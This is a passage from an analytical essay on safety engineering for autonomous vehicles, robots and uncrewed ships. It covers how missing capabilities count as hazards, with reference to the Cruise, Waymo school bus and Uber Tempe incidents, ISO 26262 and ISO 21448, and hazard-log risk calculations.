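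It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have, which is plausible because drivers typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. It also concludes that the car might not have avoided her even if it had started reacting when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timeline, in which the car still had about 23 m to travel at that point. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in little more than 8 m.

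Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but the extra speed left less room for anything unexpected.

### Checking before the car moves

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and says that the remedy, an update to the collision detection software, would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update could achieve this by keeping cars stationary after more kinds of collision, without making them any better at detecting a person underneath.

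Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the company's old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The lower rate looks optimistic. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, and at one such collision per 100 million miles, the chance of one by then would have been only about 5%. Even the lower rate isn't reassuring for a larger fleet. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would have about one such collision a year at the lower rate and one every five weeks at the higher rate.

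The missing capability is knowing, before the vehicle moves, whether a person may be under or against it. The requirement might read, "After contact with anything that may be a person, the vehicle shall stay where it is until someone has established that nobody is under or against it." As with the delivery robot, the trigger matters, because the Cruise car would have complied with a requirement that applied only when the vehicle detected a person underneath.

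A car has several sources of evidence that someone may be underneath it. The simplest is its record of who was nearby. If the software was tracking a pedestrian a few metres away and loses her just before a bump, it should assume she is involved. Developers can also fit cameras or ultrasonic sensors under the floor, although mud may cover them. Resistance at a wheel is another warning, but it appears only once the car is moving. These signs are better evidence that somebody may be there than that nobody is, so the final check should involve a person.

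Cruise had such people available. Its remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. If the car had waited even ten seconds, they could have told it to stay still. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly after any detected collision, despite public pressure on robotaxi companies to keep traffic moving. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced Cruise's design.

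Waiting for a remote answer is more practical after a collision than it was during the San Francisco power cut, when waiting cars caused harm. Collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights. If a fleet driving two million miles a week touched something that may be a person once every 100,000 miles, its remote staff would have 20 checks a week, which they could easily handle. Developers would still need exceptions for a car that is on fire or on a railway line, where staying put could kill the person underneath.

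The check also has to lead to a call for help. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services, though a bystander did so within two minutes. When the rescuers arrived, they successfully used the car's voice link to ask the remote team to keep it still. Cruise's incident team initially classed the crash as minor and didn't upgrade it to major until two hours after the impact.

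By the time Cruise briefed regulators the next day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise played or tried to play the full video in these meetings but didn't point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

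A human driver who injures someone has to stop, help and report it. At Cruise, these duties fell to software in the car, contractors in Arizona, support staff at the scene and managers in San Francisco. The contractors had seen the collision but didn't call an ambulance, and the managers who decided what to tell the public that night apparently didn't know that the car had moved again.

### Sirens, hand signals and cordons

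A car often needs to react to a siren before the ambulance comes into view. A car with several microphones can estimate the siren's direction from the small differences in when the sound reaches each one. For two microphones 1 m apart, the difference is at most 3 milliseconds. An echo from a tall building can make the siren seem to come from the wrong direction. The software must also work out whether the ambulance is approaching and which road it will take. If the ambulance is travelling at 60 km/h and the car picks up the siren at 150 m, the car has nine seconds to get out of the way, and in a narrow street, stopping where it is may be the worst response.

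The meaning of a hand signal depends on who makes it and whom it is for. A police officer's signals at a junction overrule the traffic lights, but a pedestrian making the same gesture may be waving to a friend. The car has to track the arm over several seconds, identify the person's role and judge whether the signal is meant for it or for the next lane. A uniform is strong evidence of the person's role, but it could be a costume. Developers can require less evidence for obeying "stop" than for obeying "go", because stopping for an impostor wastes a little time, while following one into a junction could kill someone.

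Cordons are hard to detect and harder to interpret. Police tape 75 mm wide, seen from 30 m away, is about five pixels high in the image from a high-definition camera with a 60-degree field of view. A car that detects the tape may plan a route round the end of it, whereas a human driver understands that the whole street is closed. A car that can't recognise a fire hose across the road treats it as a low bump, and driving over it could interrupt the firefighters' water supply.

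Some of this information is easier to send to a car than to detect with its sensors. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has applied since 1 July 2026. It requires companies that run driverless cars to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, and to fit each car with a two-way voice link so that a firefighter beside it can speak to a remote operator. Officials can also send an electronic message marking an area as closed, and the company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.

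The Department of Motor Vehicles' draft regulations for carrying out the law gave companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency officials. This would be a large improvement on the 53-minute hotline call during the power cut. The law can do little about the first few minutes of an emergency, because somebody has to arrive and decide what to close before anyone can send the message. A car that is told to leave may also be unable to. The department's freeway ban in November, prompted partly by incidents with emergency vehicles, suggests that better communication has not been enough.

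### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. The rule usually applies in both directions, and drivers must wait until the bus turns off its signals. An autonomous car therefore has to recognise the bus and its signals, know which lanes the rule covers, and keep waiting even if the road looks empty.

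On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought similar incidents were likely, given how many miles Waymo's cars were covering.

The cars had usually detected that they had to stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why they set off again. The company had programmed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way.

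In System-Theoretic Process Analysis terms, the command to stop ended too soon. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and testing either one alone might have found nothing wrong. The problem appeared only when both applied at once and the software gave priority to the wrong one. The engineers had thought of the bus as a vehicle that needs to get past, but the rule here exists to protect the children around it.

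Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and then recalled 3,067 driving systems. It knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. Twelve cited passes without a collision are far too few to show that the behaviour was safe, especially since children cross the road during only some of a bus's stops. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed the update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

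Cars continued to pass buses after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three human drivers passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car then sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In all, six vehicles passed the bus.

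In the January incident, the car behaved correctly until it received advice, so a human check is not always the safe option. Requiring the car to consult a person helps only if that person can see the signals clearly, has time to look, and knows what a wrong answer could cause. The car could also treat the answers differently, as with hand signals. It could accept "yes, keep waiting" from one agent but ask for a second opinion on "no" while its own cameras still detect flashing red lights.

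In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six school bus violations. Austin's school district recorded 19, though Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives the number as 20. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

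Waymo replies that its cars have greatly improved and have received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or police officer to record the violation. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car waited until the signals were off. Waymo could calculate this from its own logs if the software detected the buses that the cars passed.

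### Rescue at sea

Merchant ships have a more demanding duty to help strangers than any other vehicle. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires a ship's master who learns of people in distress, and is in a position to help, to go to them at full speed. A master who can't help, or who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record why in the ship's log. The rule exists because rescuers on shore may be far away. A cargo ship six nautical miles from a sinking boat can reach it in half an hour at 12 knots, while a helicopter flying at 140 knots from a base 200 miles away needs almost an hour and a half.

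An uncrewed ship would first have to detect that somebody needs help. Many distress calls are now digital messages that include the vessel's identity and position, so software can process them easily. People without a radio may only be able to signal with a torch, a flare or their arms. Seen from 500 m, a swimmer's head would span about one pixel in the camera that had difficulty detecting police tape, and waves would hide it much of the time. Thermal cameras and lenses with a narrower view help, but the ship would have to search a wide area with them continuously, even though it would find nobody on most voyages.

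Next, the ship has to report what it has found to a rescue coordination centre and change course. It must approach without running anyone down or drawing them towards the propeller. Even if it cannot lift anyone from the water, it can stand by, shelter a small boat from the wind, light the scene, relay radio messages and release a liferaft.

Recovering people from the water is the hardest part, because the deck of a cargo ship may be many metres up and people who are cold and exhausted often can't climb a ladder. SOLAS requires ships to have plans for recovering people from the water, but ordinary plans rely on a crew. An uncrewed ship would need something like a powered basket or a ramp that a remote operator can lower, and people in the water would still have to get into or onto it. Survivors who reach the deck need warmth, drinking water, a toilet and a way to talk to someone ashore, none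 of which a ship without a crew would otherwise provide.

The International Maritime Organization's drafts of its code for autonomous ships address search and rescue separately. Its members have also agreed that every such ship must have a human master, who may be on shore, so someone remains responsible for answering distress calls. Under SOLAS, which still applies, the master has this duty if they receive information that people are in distress and the ship is in a position to help.

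Both conditions become easier to avoid as ships lose their crews. A ship with poor cameras receives less information about people in distress, and a ship without recovery equipment is less able to help them. An owner could therefore reduce the master's duty by leaving out the capabilities needed to fulfil it. To prevent this, a mandatory code would have to set minimum capabilities for detecting, reporting and standing by, whatever the cargo or route. Arguably, uncrewed ships should have to do more, because a master may refuse a rescue that would seriously endanger the crew, which is not a risk on a ship without one.

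Requiring recovery equipment on every uncrewed ship is harder to justify. A small ferry working in sight of a lifeboat station could rely on the lifeboat, but a cargo ship in mid-ocean may be the only vessel for hundreds of miles. It would make sense to base the requirement on how long other help would take to arrive.

### Who should act when the machine can't

On land, the law often requires less. English law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, while German law makes it a crime to ignore someone in an emergency if one could reasonably help. An office delivery robot that drove carefully round an unconscious person would therefore break no English rule that applies to bystanders. But the porter it replaced would almost certainly have stopped, so the building has lost that source of help.

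A robot that can't give physical help can at least call someone who can. If a customer collapses, a robot waiter can stop, keep clear and alert the staff. The main objection is false alarms. If 1,000 robots each mistake a person tying a shoelace for an emergency once a month, they will make about 33 unnecessary calls a day. The robots should therefore call the staff or a remote operator first, and call the emergency services directly if nobody answers quickly. Continuous monitoring for people in distress also raises a privacy concern, which developers can limit by having the robot send images only after it detects a possible emergency.

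A remote operator is the obvious choice to take over a driver's or master's judgement, but the Cruise and Austin cases show how this can fail. The Cruise car acted before the operators could intervene, and they apparently didn't call for help. In Austin, the operator gave the wrong answer. Operators need the authority to stop a vehicle, instructions to call the emergency services whenever an injury is possible, and few enough vehicles that they can watch each one properly.

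Holding the operators alone responsible would be unfair, since they don't decide how many of them are on duty or what the cameras can show. The owner does, and should have the legal duty to make sure help follows. Manufacturers should be liable too if they sell a machine that gives its owner no way to do this.

Public services will still do most of the physical work, because paramedics and lifeboat crews have skills that a robotaxi company is unlikely to match. But they can't be everywhere. Rescue at sea depends partly on merchant crews who happen to be nearby, and shipowners pay for the time and fuel used in diverting. If owners remove those crews and leave rescue to coastguards, they save money while taxpayers fund more helicopters or people wait longer in the water. Governments could recover some of the cost by charging uncrewed ships a fee towards rescue services, with a discount for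 ships that carry their own rescue equipment.

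## How the absence of a capability is analysed as a hazard

If nobody specified that an uncrewed ship should look for people in the water, it can sail past a drowning swimmer while its cameras, computers and engines all work perfectly. A failure is a departure from what a system is supposed to do, so the absence of a capability that nobody specified doesn't count as one. To record that absence as a hazard, analysts need a definition of hazard that doesn't require a malfunction.

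### Malfunction and insufficiency

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, doesn't provide such a definition. It limits hazards to potential sources of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour", which means a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this definition implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO also says the standard covers fire, smoke or electric shock only if malfunctioning electronics directly cause them.

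*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of potholes. Analysts who follow ISO 26262 will consider a car's failure to slow down for a pothole only if slowing down for potholes is already a requirement. Without that requirement, driving into the pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction, so the analysis produces no safety requirement and the developers build nothing to handle potholes.

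A second standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), covers this gap. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), including hazards that arise from two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers required. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of each from an automated motorway driving system: uncommon road signs missing from the specification, and a front radar that can't detect objects far enough ahead.

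The same accident can have any of these causes. The table applies the road vehicle terms to an accident in which the office delivery robot hits a person lying on the floor.

| Why the robot didn't stop | Type of cause | Standard that would cover it in a road vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The cable to its floor-level sensor has come loose | Malfunction | ISO 26262 |
| The sensor works but detects dark clothing only at very short range | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
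| Nobody required the robot to detect people on the floor, so it has no such sensor | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 |

An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis would record all three as a stop command "not provided" and then look for the causes. Each cause calls for a different remedy: a repair, a better sensor or a new requirement.

Which of the two insufficiencies applies depends partly on how the specification is worded. If it requires the robot to detect "all people", the missing sensor is a failure to meet the specification. If it requires the robot to detect only "people who are standing", the specification is inadequate. ISO 21448 treats the gap as a hazard in both cases, which is its main improvement on ISO 26262.

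ISO 21448 also classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and developers are supposed to keep reducing the number of hazardous ones. A scenario with people on the floor is both unknown and hazardous if nobody has thought of it. As with the categories in an environmental survey, somebody still has to think of the specific scenario.

ISO is preparing a second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The working draft reached its current stage in July 2026 and keeps the same wording on scope. ISO has also marked *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers hazard analysis, for revision.

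### Koopman and Widen's objections

Koopman, the safety engineer who reviewed the Cruise reports, and Widen, a law professor, argue that even together the two standards are inadequate for driverless vehicles. They identify four things that a human driver used to handle and that the definitions largely leave out.

Autonomous vehicles have to cope with an open world. Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to reduce the risk to a reasonable level before release, though they can keep improving the vehicle afterwards. Koopman and Widen doubt that this will always be possible, because there may be very many hazards that each occur very rarely.

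Another safety-specific capability is staying within operating limits. Definitions of safety usually apply to a stated environment, and a person is responsible for keeping the machine inside it. Koopman and Widen therefore want to remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case.

Their third objection concerns harm to the wider system the vehicle is part of. A robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation may reduce its own crash risk while blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person, so an analyst who counts only injuries would have difficulty recording them as hazards.

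The last is compliance with legal and ethical limits that can't be expressed as an amount of risk. If automated vehicles halved total road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed, many people would reasonably object. Koopman and Widen also consider a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear. Even if this prevented some rear-end collisions, the car would be breaking the law by design.

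One proposal defines safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which an acceptable level of risk is only one. A "loss" would include harm to society as well as injury and damage. One constraint might be that a vehicle must leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates. A car without that capability would violate the constraint every time it stayed in the lanes, so developers could record the missing capability before anybody was hurt.

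This would help with capabilities that protect people at a distance, but a team would still have to think of each constraint. If it forgets fire engines when it lists hazards, it may also forget them when it lists constraints. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as a starting point for discussion.

They also argue against relying on engineers to interpret the existing terms more broadly, because a company that mainly wants to comply at low cost has a strong incentive to choose the narrowest interpretation. UL 4600, the standard that lists prompts for safety cases, already counts damage to property and the environment as losses, but it lets whoever writes each safety case decide what "safe" means.

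### How far the standards answer the objections

The standards' defenders can reply that ISO 26262 should be read alongside other standards. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024), a presentation by the head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, divides the causes of unsafe behaviour among three standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, ISO 21448 with intended behaviour, and ISO/SAE 21434 with malicious action. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) states that an acceptable level of safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from "every hazard associated with the intended functionality and its implementation". On this reading, a missing capability falls within the scope of ISO 21448.

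Werling and colleagues offer a more practical reply, the framework that BMW used for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They agree that the existing standards are not enough to validate such systems, and report that dividing the work between standards causes duplication and can leave gaps in responsibility. They therefore start with one analysis of the vehicle's behaviour. At this stage, the analysts consider only whether failing to brake, for example, would be dangerous in a given scenario, regardless of whether the cause is a software bug, a limited sensor or a missing requirement.

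This answer works well where the danger is a crash. It removes the need to decide whether a gap is a malfunction, and a team can adopt it without waiting for new definitions. But Werling and colleagues measure risk by the frequency of injuries and deaths, and focus on crashes that the automated vehicle causes. A car that delays an ambulance does not raise that figure, so Koopman and Widen's objection about harm to the wider system still applies. Werling and colleagues also acknowledge that they know of no method that can claim to identify every hazard.

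### One entry in a hazard log

Developers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, what they have done about it and how much risk remains. The entry below is for the delivery robot without a floor-level sensor, and its figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The robot is carrying a package along a corridor. A person is kneeling or lying on the floor ahead, below the height at which its scanner measures |
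| Demand | The robot must stop or go round without touching the person. This is likely to be necessary twice in 10,000 operating hours |
| Consequence | The robot hits the person's hand or head. One in ten such encounters causes an injury if the robot doesn't respond |
| Cause | No requirement covers people below scanner height. All parts of the robot work as specified |
| Measure | Require the robot to detect people at floor level, fit and test a low sensor, and keep the robot out of occupied corridors until this is done |
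| Residual risk | With a sensor that fails on one demand in 100, about 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per operating hour. The safety manager reviews this figure every six months |

The scenario describes the circumstances without mentioning a fault. If the analysts had begun with "the scanner fails", they would have recorded a broken scanner but not the gap below a working one.

A demand is an occasion when the robot needs the capability. The frequency of demands depends on the building and the people in it, so the developers can estimate it before designing a sensor. They might ask cleaners and maintenance staff how often they work on the floor, or watch a corridor for several weeks. Two demands per 10,000 hours is about one every two and a half years for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, so a short trial with one robot would probably not include any.

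To estimate the consequence, developers need to consider what happens if the robot does nothing. Not every encounter causes an injury, because the person may move away or the robot may only brush against a sleeve. The estimate should be based on the robot's mass and speed and the parts of the body it could hit. An average may hide serious cases, such as when a person has collapsed and can't move away, and the robot is more likely to hit their head.

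A missing capability is easiest to misdescribe in the cause field. An analyst used to analysing failures may write "person not detected by scanner" and recommend a second scanner as a backup, but a scanner at the same height will miss the same people. Recording the cause as "no requirement" leads to a different measure and prompts the team to check what else the requirements leave out.

The temporary measure, keeping the robot out of occupied corridors, reduces the number of demands, while the permanent one, the sensor, makes the robot more likely to respond to them. The log should record which measure is in force, because the risk will rise again if somebody lifts the restriction before the sensor is ready. The sensor also needs its own entry, since it may stop the robot when nobody is there.

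### Calculating the rate of harm

The figure for residual risk comes from multiplying three of the quantities in the log:

$$\text{harm rate} = \text{demand rate} \times P(\text{no adequate response}) \times P(\text{harm without an adequate response})$$

Werling and colleagues use the same calculation for short-lived situations, but split the last term into the probability of a collision and the probability that the collision injures somebody. If the capability is absent, the probability of no adequate response is 1.

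| Capability | Demands per hour | Probability of no adequate response | Probability of harm | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Present, fails on one demand in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

At these rates, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would cause about 40 injuries a year without the capability and one every two and a half years with it. Even a sensor that falls well short of perfect can greatly reduce injuries.

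The calculation can also show that a missing capability is acceptable. Werling and colleagues give the example of a tree falling across a motorway between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that a car in a traffic jam would encounter this about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts, every such event causes a collision, and each collision has a 0.1 chance of severe injury, the rate of severe injury is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They accept this rate and write no requirement for falling trees.

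Werling and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They assume one such encounter every 50 hours and a 0.1 chance of death if the car drives on. Without a response, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour, which is plainly unacceptable. If the developers allow only 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this scenario, they can rearrange the formula to find that the car may fail to respond in no more than one in two million encounters. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose their numbers to explain the method and sacrificed some realism to do so.

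The three factors may also depend on one another. Suppose the robot's sensor fails on one demand in 100 overall, but all of these failures involve people who have collapsed and can't move away. If half of those people would be injured, the correct product of the last two factors is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Using the average probability of harm, 0.1, gives 0.001, a fifth of the correct value. The developers should calculate the rate for collapsed people separately.

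A hazard that isn't in the log is a more serious problem. Suppose the log contains ten other hazards, each with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, but nobody has thought of people on the floor. The calculated total is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or about four injuries a year across the fleet. The true total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 44 a year. Leaving out the hazard has the same effect on the total as setting its rate to zero. If the developers halve all ten listed rates, the calculated total will also halve, but the true total will fall by less than 5%.

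Once the fleet is operating, the developers would soon notice 44 injuries instead of four and realise that something was missing. Very rare hazards are harder to find, which is why Koopman and Widen worry about large numbers of them. A thousand unlisted hazards at 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour each would together add 20 injuries a year across the fleet, but each hazard would cause an injury only about once in 50 years. The developers could investigate every accident and fix its cause and still not noticeably reduce the total.

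Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, include untreated hazards among the reasons to doubt a case. They call these reasons "defeaters" and recommend writing them into the argument so that somebody has to answer them. For the delivery robot, a reviewer could write, "The log omits people on the floor." The more general doubt, "The log may be incomplete," is also fair, but the developers can never fully remove it.

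### What a list of functions left out at a depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) leaves such gaps in its analysis of a prototype that moves delivery vans around a depot without drivers. Sensors around the depot track vehicles and people, and ten times a second a central computer sends each van a path to follow. The vans have their own short-range sensors and can brake in an emergency. Workers can stop nearby vans by pressing a button.

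Pandey and colleagues followed ISO 26262. They examined each function with four guide words: "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". This produced eight hazards:

- the van's obstacle detection stops working;
- its brakes fail;
- it accelerates when it shouldn't;
- it loses contact with the central computer;
- its contact with the computer is intermittent;
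- the depot's sensors fail;
- the computer predicts movements wrongly;
- the emergency stop is unavailable.

For all eight, the hazardous event is "collision with pedestrian". Pandey and colleagues then rated the necessary safety measures by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. A rating of QM (quality management) means ordinary good practice is enough. The depot's obstacle detection needs ASIL C if vans travel fast among people, but only QM if they travel slowly and people's access is restricted. They sensibly recommend starting with slow vans in restricted areas.

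Every hazard in the list is a fault in a function the designers had decided to include. The list of functions doesn't include checking that nobody is under or inside a van before it moves. A mechanic lying beneath a van at a charging point may be hidden from the depot's sensors, and the van could receive a correct path, follow it accurately and run the mechanic over. None of the four guide words would reveal this hazard, because there is no checking function to apply them to.

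Some listed functions also have no corresponding hazard. The system is supposed to detect fire and smoke and have procedures for emergencies, but the table has no entry for losing either ability. Combining the ten groups of requirements with four guide words gives 40 combinations, so the eight published hazards can't represent every possible fault. Every entry ends in a collision, so a van that blocks the way out during a fire would not fit in the table as it stands.

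The specification itself contains an error that the guide words didn't reveal. It requires a van to stop if it loses contact with the central computer for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues explain this limit by saying that the van's own sensors have a range of 10 m and that a van at 15 mph travels 10 m in three seconds. It actually travels about 20 m in that time, and covers 10 m in 1.5 seconds. A van that waits three seconds before it starts to stop is obeying its specification, so an analyst looking for departures from it would find nothing wrong.

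The rating for the van's own obstacle detection has a similar problem. Pandey and colleagues limit it to level B because the van's emergency braking gives some protection even without the depot's sensors. But the braking relies on a signal from that same obstacle detection, so if the detection fails, the braking won't operate either.

The study is presented as a functional safety analysis, so it isn't meant to cover everything. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 would be the natural way to look for the missing functions. The analysts could begin by listing everyone who might be in the depot and where they might be when a van starts to move.

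### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A search for broken parts would therefore have explained very little.

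She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the designers had not provided for pedestrians who did this. The software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but its classification alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it often treated her as stationary.

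The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second. Its designers had added this delay because they were worried about false alarms, and it gave the software time to check the danger or the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the software calculated that the maximum braking it was permitted to use could not prevent the collision. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

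The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

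The NTSB didn't classify these gaps under ISO 21448, but most of them fit its categories.

| Gap | Likely category | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| No goal of crossing away from crosswalks | Insufficiency of specification | The software can now predict such crossings |
| Unstable classification of the woman | Performance insufficiency | It keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes |
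| One-second delay, and no hard braking to reduce an impact | Insufficiency of specification | It brakes without the delay, even if it can't prevent the collision |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Insufficiency of specification, through the removal of a backup | The Volvo system stays on |

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have reduced the speed from 39 mph to only about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the higher limit that Uber adopted later. The system lost far more time than the delay in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognising that the car was going to hit her. Uber's own simulation found that its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

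The scheme also shows that the demand was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, "routinely" according to one part of the report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for such encounters, but didn't give the software an equivalent capability.

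A hazard log would have listed the safety measure as "operator takes over". The operator in Tempe was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. If the software could not be relied on to respond, the probability of no adequate response depended largely on her attention. If a pedestrian appeared at a random moment of that trip, there was about a one in three chance that she was looking down. Not every glance down would have led to a collision, but an assumed rate of one failure in 100 demands would have been far too low.

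The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But if the log had listed only "operator distracted" as the cause, the obvious remedy would have been stricter supervision, and the car would still have made no provision for people crossing there the next time an operator was distracted.

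### Missing capabilities in recall law

Under American law, a vehicle can be recalled even if no part has broken. NHTSA can act when a vehicle fails to meet a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Koopman and Widen explain that the federal standards mainly concern conventional vehicle features, so a gap in an automated driving system usually has to count as a defect to justify a recall. NHTSA may treat a design or a pattern of behaviour as a defect if the agency can link it to a pattern of accidents or other losses.

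One of Koopman and Widen's examples is Tesla's recall of software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, as Tesla had programmed it to do. Another recall followed at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which caused 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen report that this recall didn't depend on a specific fault that engineers could reproduce. Across the crashes, the system did too little to stop drivers using it outside its intended conditions and to make them watch the road. Preventing such use and keeping drivers attentive are safety-specific capabilities, and NHTSA treated their inadequacy as a safety defect. The Cruise and Waymo school bus recalls, like the stop sign recall, concerned software that had behaved as programmed.

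Manufacturers are expected to act before a pattern of accidents emerges. NHTSA (2016) states in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technology that manufacturers have a continuing duty to look for safety concerns and reduce the risks. Chemical Facility Security News (2016) quotes a passage from the bulletin according to which a software defect exists once the root cause of the hazard is known.

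This gives the hazard log some legal weight. If the manufacturer of a car already on sale writes "no requirement covers people crossing away from crosswalks" in the log, it has recorded the root cause of a hazard and will find it hard to claim ignorance. A company might be tempted to leave the entry out for that reason, but its other records may still show that it knew about the hazard, as Uber's training course for operators did.

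## How a faulty safety capability is analysed as a hazard

The delivery robot's hazard log requires a floor-level sensor so that the robot stops for people lying or kneeling in its way. The sensor will sometimes also stop the robot for a shadow or a strip of shiny tape. That stop can hurt someone walking close behind with a hot drink, and a robot without the sensor would not have stopped.

A safety capability can fail in two ways. In a missed activation, it responds to a demand too late, too weakly or not at all. In a false activation, it responds when there is no demand. Developers have to analyse both, because making a capability more sensitive usually reduces missed activations but increases false ones.

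### What can go wrong with automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking is clearly outside a car's mission, because the car can complete almost every trip without it. It applies the brakes when a radar or camera detects that the car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted. Once analysts list it as a function, the usual guide words work well on it.

| Guide word | What the braking does | Possible consequence |
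|---|---|---|
| Omission | It doesn't operate as the car approaches a stationary lorry | The car hits the lorry at full speed |
| Commission | It operates on an empty road | The car behind runs into the back |
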